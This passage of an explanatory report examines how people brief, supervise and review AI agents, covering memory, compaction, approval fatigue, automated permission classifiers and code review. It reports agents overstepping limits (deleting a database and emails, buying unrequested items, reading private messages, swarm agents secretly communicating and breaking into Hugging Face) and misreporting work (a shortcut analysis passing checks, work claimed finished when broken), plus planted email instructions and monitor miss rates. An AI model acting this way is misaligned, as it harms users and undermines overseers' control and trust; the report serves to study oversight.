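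That sentence works only if the code is right, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team wrote a new rule to end an old practice, the agent would keep following the old practice. In the supplier office, the equivalent sentence would lead the agent to copy whatever people did last year, including their mistakes.

### Memory across sessions

With memory, an agent saves notes in one session and reads them in a later one, so the manager doesn't have to write everything down. The evidence that this helps is fairly weak so far. *VibeMemBench* (2026) selected 111 coding tasks on which notes from earlier work in the same project had helped one model. When five other models received the same notes, they all took fewer steps, but their success rates rose by only 0 to 4.5 points, and each result was compatible with no effect. When four existing memory systems produced and chose the notes instead, the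 agent did no better than with no memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system. The benefit would probably be even smaller on ordinary tasks, because a useful note may not exist for them.

*REM* (2026) tried several ways of summarizing earlier work for an agent at the start of a task. The agent solved 22 to 24 of 99 tasks with these summaries and 23 without them. An organized document of past experience, which the system maintained over time, raised the average from 24.9% to 27.6%, but that could also be chance. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), however, reports consistent gains from memories of other kinds of coding task, with general insights helping most. It counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, a more generous standard than most users would apply.

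The table summarizes the experiments that compared the same model's success with and without added context:

| Added context | Study | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' instruction file | Gloaguen and colleagues | +2.4%, possibly chance |
| Generated instruction file | Gloaguen and colleagues | −0.5% and −2%, possibly chance |
| Full instruction file | Khatri | About +2 points (Claude Code) and −2 points (Codex), possibly chance |
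| Skills prepared by people | *SkillsBench* | +16.6 points |
| Self-generated skills | *Skill∞* | −2.6 points |
| Notes that had helped another model | *VibeMemBench* | 0 to +4.5 points, possibly chance |
| Notes chosen by memory systems | *VibeMemBench* | −5.5 to +2.0 points |
| Managed record of experience | *REM* | +2.7 points, possibly chance |

Memory can also preserve a mistake. In the talk *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Anthropic employee Martin (2026) describes an agent playing Pokémon that saved a wrong note about its location and then fell through the same trapdoor in five out of five attempts. Anthropic's remedy is to have a model check the notes between sessions against records of what happened. Here the review corrected the note, and the agent avoided the trapdoor. Martin calls the result anecdotal, though results on other tests reportedly improved too.

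### What a summary loses

Even within one session, an agent can lose what a person told it when the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, using models to check which of 269 user instructions survived the next summary, and found that 81% did. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

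Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue working, and it can continue without the rules. An agent can also work out what it was building from the half-finished program, but a file it was not supposed to touch looks like any other file. The losses add up because each summary builds on the last. In another test, which had three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the request for a summary explicitly mentioned constraints. The number of missing rules varied greatly by model, averaging 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

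For the two models with the most compaction data and large context windows, test scores hardly changed with how often the harness compacted the history. So a manager who looks only at the finished work may see nothing wrong when compaction drops a constraint, just as when nobody stated it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complied until a summary dropped the instruction. When the user then asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails.

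Summaries lose facts as well as rules. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. The agent was stopped partway through each task, one of 12 models compressed its history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models.

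In research tasks, where the findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% with early compaction to 34.6% with late compaction. In coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because more of the work was already saved in files. When a summary left out something important, the agent often repeated work until it reached its step limit. When a summary turned a tentative finding into a firm one, the agent tended to stop too early. The loss in everyday use is probably smaller, because the experiment compressed even short histories and allowed no more steps than the original run had needed.

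A subagent's report to the agent that started it is also a summary, so "these two suppliers are probably the same company" can become "these two suppliers are the same company". The choice of model to write the summary can matter. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, summarized for it. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own.

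Martin recommends keeping the complete record of a session outside the context window, so that the agent can look up what the summary omits. Salle and colleagues tried something similar and found no improvement in test scores. Such a record might still help with rules lost from the summary, which those scores mostly don't measure, but an agent has little reason to look up a rule it no longer knows about. Putting lasting rules in an instruction file that the harness reloads after each compaction should be safer. Otherwise the person has to notice that a rule is missing and interrupt the agent to repeat it.

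### OpenAI's experiment with Codex

The most detailed account of a team organizing its knowledge for agents comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product by having Codex write all the code, including the tests and documentation. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

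Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. The team began with one large AGENTS.md, which crowded the task out of the context window, went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications, plans with decision records, and quality grades for each part of the product. If the engineers settled a design question in a chat, someone had to record the outcome in the repository, because Codex could not see it otherwise. Lopopolo compares this to briefing a new hire who joins three months later.

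The team also gave Codex access to the running product. Codex could start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, take screenshots, and search the logs and performance measurements. An engineer could then ask it to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure the result without anyone copying numbers into the conversation. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

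People still chose what to work on, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results. When Codex failed, they tried to identify the missing tool, document or rule, and had Codex add it. Codex also copied weak patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents check regularly for violations.

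This is good evidence that a team can work this way, but weaker evidence of how much the documents contributed. OpenAI sells Codex, the tenfold saving is the team's own estimate, and no second team built the same product without the documents for comparison. The team also started with an empty repository, so it had no old, undocumented decisions to recover. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will carry over to other projects without a similar investment. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, adds that a harness can make only some of a developer's experience explicit, and should direct human input to where it matters most.

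### Privacy, security and upkeep

An agent that can search recorded calls for a salesperson's promise can also read everything else people said on those calls. The privacy risk grows when many people share one agent. Martin describes an Anthropic agent that works through the chat program Slack, serves a whole organization and has its own login, so it can find out whether a colleague has already answered a question. A company that uses such an agent has to make sure it doesn't reveal salaries or complaints to people who aren't allowed to see them.

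Access also increases the damage an agent can do, as PocketOS discovered when its agent found a powerful access token in an unrelated file. Martin recommends keeping passwords and tokens separate from the environment in which the agent runs code. Software Mansion advises limiting what each password or token permits, and checking what the provider of a remote machine keeps in its logs and saved copies. Letting an agent read more documents is also risky, because a supplier's email could contain a planted instruction to change a bank account. Models are trained to distrust tool results, which is a defense against such instructions, so weakening that training just to solve the problem of outdated instruction files would be unwise.

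Writing things down also takes time. If the manager spends 10 minutes writing a clear note about the treasurer's rule, and the note saves a 2-minute explanation each time, the manager recovers that time after five uses. But the manager also has to keep the note up to date. Checking 50 notes every three months, at 2 minutes each, takes 100 minutes. Skipping the check is risky because an agent will probably follow an outdated rule, whereas it might have asked if it had no rule.

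Agents can do some of this upkeep. OpenAI's team has one that looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the added sentence also included an instruction to report any conflicts, and both agents did so in all 160 runs, which gives a team a list of lines to fix. But an agent can find an outdated line only if it has something to compare the document with. If the treasurer no longer needs to approve foreign suppliers and no file records the change, the agent won't know until somebody tells it.

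## Approving, watching and interrupting agents while they work

Agents are less likely to make mistakes when they have a clear request and the right documents, but they still can. How much supervision helps depends on whether the person notices mistakes in time to stop them, and the evidence so far suggests that people often don't.

### Before, during and after an action

Suppose an agent is archiving 600 duplicate supplier records. The operations manager can have it ask before each change, let it run while watching the log, or go through the log once it has finished. These demand different things of the manager and let different mistakes through:

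| Form of oversight | What the person must know | How fast they must act | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the action will change, and whether the task calls for it | At their own pace, since the agent waits | Steps that look harmless one at a time |
| Monitoring, with the power to interrupt | What the work should look like at this stage | Before the next step they can't undo, sometimes within seconds | Fast mistakes, and mistakes that look like normal progress |
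| Auditing afterwards | How the agent reached its result, and how it should have | Before anyone relies on the result | Harm that nobody can undo |

Approval can stop a mistake before it has any effect, but a reviewer learns little from a single request. Archiving one supplier looks fine, and the reviewer may have to see forty such requests before noticing that the agent is archiving every supplier in Portugal. Someone watching the log could spot the pattern sooner, if the agent works slowly enough. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which left little time to read a command and stop it. Auditors have more time, but they can only repair damage. Auditing is therefore reasonable for archived records, which the manager can restore, but poorly suited to payments.

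### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight is effective if the person can notice that something is going wrong and change the outcome, and nominal if they are merely present. For example, a manager's approval is nominal when an agent asks permission to run a script and nothing shows what the script does. Oversight is also nominal if the manager sees what is wrong but only a colleague on holiday can stop the agent.

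*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, divides effective oversight into four parts. People need to know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. Companies that build agents tend to focus on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But being able to pause an agent doesn't help people who can't tell when to do it. Passi and Singh warn that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

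The same person can oversee an agent effectively for some kinds of mistakes and only nominally for others. The operations manager will notice a rude email to a supplier, but probably not a database change that breaks next month's tax report.

People can feel similarly in control under forms of oversight that block different amounts of overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these, while those who set rules in advance blocked 40%. Both groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between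 them. The choices had no real consequences, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so some approvals may not have been lapses.

### Oversight in a fruit-fly laboratory

Passi and Singh's argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well agents carry out ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's numbers fell within the permitted range, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the team audited the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly, which happened to be close to average, to represent the whole group.

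The laboratory's lead researcher also showed how a person can monitor an analysis without following every step. The task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a plot of the two should show one line rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, the researcher knows at a glance that an earlier step went wrong. Passi and Singh want agents' interfaces to show cues like this, because a scrolling log of everything the agent does is too much to take in.

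Even a good cue doesn't reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0, and others 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

The scientists also practiced what Passi and Singh call steering, setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. They disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt revealed the agent's own assumptions, while a detailed one risked giving it the solution, so that the test would measure the prompt instead of the agent. In one small trial, the detailed prompt led to slightly better results but made the agent more expensive to run. Outside a test, the prompt can safely include the method, but someone has to take the time to write it.

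Auditing takes time too. Passi and Singh cite another team's study in which a system of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. An auditor reading 250 words a minute would need 29 minutes to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

The fruit-fly cases come from one laboratory's tests, so they show what a hidden failure can look like but not how common such failures are.

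### Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a much larger sample. It analyzes millions of interactions in Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the fall of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work. The earlier increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks models can already handle more independence than people give them. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3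 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced people also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The most common reasons were:

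| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
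| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that Claude has some ability to recognize its own uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether Claude asked the right questions or asked them at the right time.

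Anthropic could see only single tool calls, not whole sessions, from the agents that customers had built. A human was involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the share is lower on complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come from experienced people who give agents more freedom.

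Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved and 80% had some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The true shares are probably lower, because when Anthropic checked the labels, it found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is still a lot of actions when the total runs into the millions.

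### Better-aimed supervision or growing complacency

Anthropic favors the reassuring explanation of these figures that experienced people stop approving routine steps and save their attention for when the agent goes off course. On this view, the rise in interruptions shows that they are watching.

Another possible explanation for the figures is that people get tired of the prompts, turn them off and notice less. Without approval requests to refuse, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even among people who watch less closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced people may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the change may only reflect people discovering the setting, since the product asked for approval by default.

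About a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. Nearly as many happened because Claude was slow or stuck, or because the person no longer needed its help. People who interrupted for these latter reasons were paying some attention, but they weren't necessarily catching mistakes.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to know how often the agent went wrong and how many of those mistakes people stopped. People who interrupt 9% of turns could be catching every serious mistake if one turn in twenty contains one, but they would be missing more than half if one in five does. Researchers could follow the same people over many months, match tasks by difficulty, and check how often and how early each person stopped a serious mistake. As approvals decrease, the share of mistakes people catch should hold steady or rise if supervision is becoming better aimed, and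 fall if people are becoming complacent.

### How developers describe their own oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers described four kinds of oversight work. They set limits and standing instructions before starting, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

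The developers watched the agents very little. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mainly skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Interrupting did not always help. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

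This makes it less convincing that experienced people actively monitor their agents, at least for 2025. But the developers sensibly chose not to watch because they had split their work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly and that they could check afterward. People who leave an agent running for hours may behave differently. Also, twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

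The developers also sped up their reviews by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimming for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects still seems the riskiest, because developers are least able to notice mistakes there.

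Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers a year later. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reading the code can't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or open a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

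In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. How much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the kind of work, so one person may closely supervise a risky job that another would hardly supervise at all. Most developers said agents had reduced their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own experience, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the responses, many because people had completed the survey suspiciously fast.

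### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that constant prompts lead to approval fatigue, and is the source of the widely quoted figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are tired, because an alert person would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder.

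In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt partway through a coding session for a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue could explain that decline but not the whole problem, since five out of six testers approved the command even early on. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and may have wanted to finish. People probably do better with their own files, though it's hard to say how much.

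The approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, people had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could not have made an informed decision.

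Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. This is a problem for any harness that uses past approvals to decide which requests to stop asking about, because those approvals may reflect a tired person's habit rather than a preference.

### Skills that fade without practice

Automation can also erode the skills a person needs to oversee it, and unlike fatigue, this doesn't wear off overnight. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so after years of monitoring, a formerly expert operator may be as clumsy as a beginner when a fault demands unusual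 skill.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. A programmer is in much the same position when they return to an agent after three hours and have to decide at once whether to let it change a live database.

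Watching for rare faults is hard even for skilled people. Bainbridge cites studies showing that nobody can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice. The first generation of operators can draw on skills they learned by doing the work manually, but their successors will never have had those skills.

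The half-hour limit applies to watching when there is little to see, so it may not apply directly to agents, which produce too much to read. The problem of lost practice applies more clearly, and Anthropic's engineers were already worried about it in 2025.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They reason that nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand, and that checking the final output misses some errors, so a person has to judge the agent's actions while it works. This takes alertness, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the field. They argue that long use of automation weakens all three, so overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

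They also describe how the damage could spread to the models, since developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which encourage people to look less closely.

The claim that judging an agent requires alertness and expertise is convincing. The evidence that overseeing agents destroys them is weaker, since much of it comes from studies of older automation and chatbot use, and from people's own accounts. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but that doesn't show that a programmer has become worse at spotting a bad command. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and don't document a case. Passi is also an author of both *The Oversight Fallacy* and the developer interviews,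 so the three works aren't independent of one another.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in the middle of a changing plan, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can also adapt by delegating smaller tasks, as the developers in the interviews did. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that no interface can relieve a person's fatigue or supply expertise they lack. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, while laws and safety rules require human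 oversight now.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The simplest remedy is to ask people to review fewer actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how a reviewer tires, and shows that asking them about more actions can make the outcome less safe.

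Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, ten of them harmful. A manager who sees all 200 soon stops reading and catches one of the ten. If software instead selects 20 requests, including eight of the harmful ones, and the manager reads them properly, he might catch six of the eight, even though the other two harmful requests never reach him.

This depends on the software choosing well and on people using the time they save to look more carefully. Yan's experiment casts some doubt on the second condition. In one group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in this group still approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. The session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. Fewer prompts may help people who are tired but not those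 who see nothing wrong with a request.

Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was counted. Participants could tell the agent to always take a certain kind of action, never take it, or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked.

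### Automated permission decisions

Software can also decide whether to allow an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model compares potentially harmful actions with what the user asked for and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorized. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness brings in a person. Anthropic began making this mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

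In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Software is clearly better than inattentive reviewers like these.

Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backward for people who check every action carefully, and it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which agents had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that endless confirmation prompts don't produce safe behavior. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that got through, wants more independent tests,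 and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Neither people nor software can catch every unwanted action by checking permissions alone. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. An agent allowed to edit the supplier list, for instance, could rewrite the payment terms without being asked.

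### Interfaces and working conditions that support judgment

To make good decisions, people need a prompt that shows what they are deciding. "Archive 40 suppliers, reversible for 30 days" is easier to judge than the command that does it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about granting more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also let a person change the details of a proposed action, which helps when the action is nearly right.

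Mitchell and colleagues go further and recommend deliberate friction, such as having reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption an important approval rests on. They also suggest showing related actions together, which would help the manager notice that all forty suppliers are Portuguese. To preserve people's skills, they propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. Passi and Singh add that organizations must give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent.

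All of this takes up reviewers' scarce attention, so it makes sense mainly for decisions with serious consequences. Reviewers may also dislike it. One proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether people catch them. That would measure oversight directly, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. In 1983, Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

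### A ban on large swarms

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026), who has co-written a book on agents, proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. He argues that a human can stay in the loop only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that the potential for harm grows with the number of agents. Having agents monitor one another is not yet a solution. A Google DeepMind paper that relies on the idea calls it an important unsolved problem.

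Davenport points to an OpenAI training exercise with 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In another case, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and could not rule out that the agents had seen the data of a researcher who was close to a solution.

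These are good reasons to worry about swarms, but the limit of ten is Davenport's estimate, not a measurement. The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each agent can work usefully alone, so no single number fits every task. One agent with access to the payroll may need more supervision than a hundred that each check a page of a proof. A ban would also have ruled out the Navier–Stokes solution, which mathematicians can check for correctness without following every agent.

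Restricting what agents can access seems a better-targeted rule than restricting their number. Davenport could reply that OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted environment. A limit on numbers would be easier to state, but one agent can start many subagents, so regulators would have to decide which of them count.

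## Questioning and correcting finished work

After an agent finishes, someone has to decide whether to use the result. Checking it takes time and attention, and can take longer than producing it. For example, a report that an agent writes in ten minutes can take a person all afternoon to check.

### Why checking can take longer than producing

Suppose the sales director at the operations manager's company asks an agent for a report on last year's sales. An analyst who had written the report would remember which orders they left out, where the data looked odd and which total they didn't fully trust. The director has no such memory of the work, and the report mentions only a few of the dozens of choices like these that the agent made.

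Programmers have the same problem with agents' code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, notes that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it, and their reasoning usually disappears once the code is finished. Reviewers used to check a change against its author's intent. Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that they now have to work out that intent first.

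Fluent writing makes mistakes harder to see. A colleague who is unsure of a number often hedges, but an agent can present a guessed number as smoothly as one it checked. Omissions are even harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. If a report leaves out refunds, a reader will notice only if they already know that refunds belong there.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to review code they hadn't written. About half had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often received work that agents reported as finished when parts were missing or broken. Yet 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. An agent can reduce the total workload while making the remaining work harder, for example by replacing a day of routine work with an hour of difficult reading. But half of the developers also said that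 they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long, so some of the reduction in workload may come from skipping checks.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about code changes written by people and by AI. To approve a person's change, 41% mainly wanted tests of the risky behavior and 29% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. For an AI's change, 24% wanted tests and 55% wanted to do the reasoning themselves, which takes more effort. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 19% would block a person's change and 44% would block an AI's.

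People may be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed changes. Labeling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

### How far reviewers have fallen behind

The most widely quoted figures on review come from companies that sell tools for managing code. One of them, Faros AI, reported that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and that 31.3% more code changes were merged without any review. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), Faros used data on 22,000 developers and compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Those periods may also have differed in other ways. A code change can spend most of its time in review waiting for someone to open it, so the rise in review time doesn't mean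 that people read for five times as long.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found in data from code repositories that agents' proposed changes were merged faster than people's, though the difference was negligible. A quick merge can mean that the change was easy or that the reviewer hardly looked, so this finding isn't necessarily reassuring.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The table shows how those who had reviewed code before AI began writing it think reviewing has changed. The rest of each group reported no change.

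| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared in several changes | 24% | 32% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

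Descriptions of changes have improved while authors have become less able to explain the changes themselves, probably because agents write good descriptions and people submit work they haven't read closely. One interviewee asked authors why they had done something and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

The survey doesn't support Faros's figure on unreviewed changes. Respondents reported no significant change in how often colleagues merged work they had wanted to review. But only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those respondents all worked for one company and were comparing the present with their memory of the past.

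Respondents also chose the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen. The most popular, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, followed by telling reviewers what the author intended and decided, at 26%. Both make sense, because the person who directed the agent knows what they asked for and can check the result against it more easily than someone else can.

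### Working, understood and worth doing

A result can work without anyone understanding it, and even a working result that people understand well may not have been worth the effort, so understanding and worth need different checks.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' descriptions of how they check AI-written code. In 53% of the descriptions, the scientist ran the code to see whether it finished without errors, which reveals a crash but not a wrong formula. Only 23% mentioned inspecting the output, 19% reading the code and 7.5% comparing the output with a known result.

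Even thorough tests can miss faults that nobody thought to test for. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but introduced a new fault in the way people nearly always view mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change.

Later results can also give reassurance about some problems without revealing others. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written code, but that engineers withdrew it less often after release. The checks before release therefore seem to have caught the obvious faults. The computing cost of functions written largely by AI grew by 31%, compared with 25% for mostly human-written ones, but withdrawal rates are unlikely to reflect this difference because engineers are unlikely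 to withdraw a program for being slightly inefficient.

People need to understand a piece of work to explain it, change it or notice when it no longer fits their situation. A sales director can use a correct total without understanding the calculation, but can't tell whether the same calculation will still be correct after the company opens a third office.

To judge whether work was worth doing, the director has to ask what would have happened without it. METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the real gain. One staff member reviewed eight finished changes and judged that about three and a half of them, accounting for 47% of the estimated time, would never have happened without AI.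 Such work can be useful, but it was evidently not a priority.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent estimated that they worked three times as fast but created only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. METR suspects that even the lower estimates are too high.

### An experiment on speed and understanding

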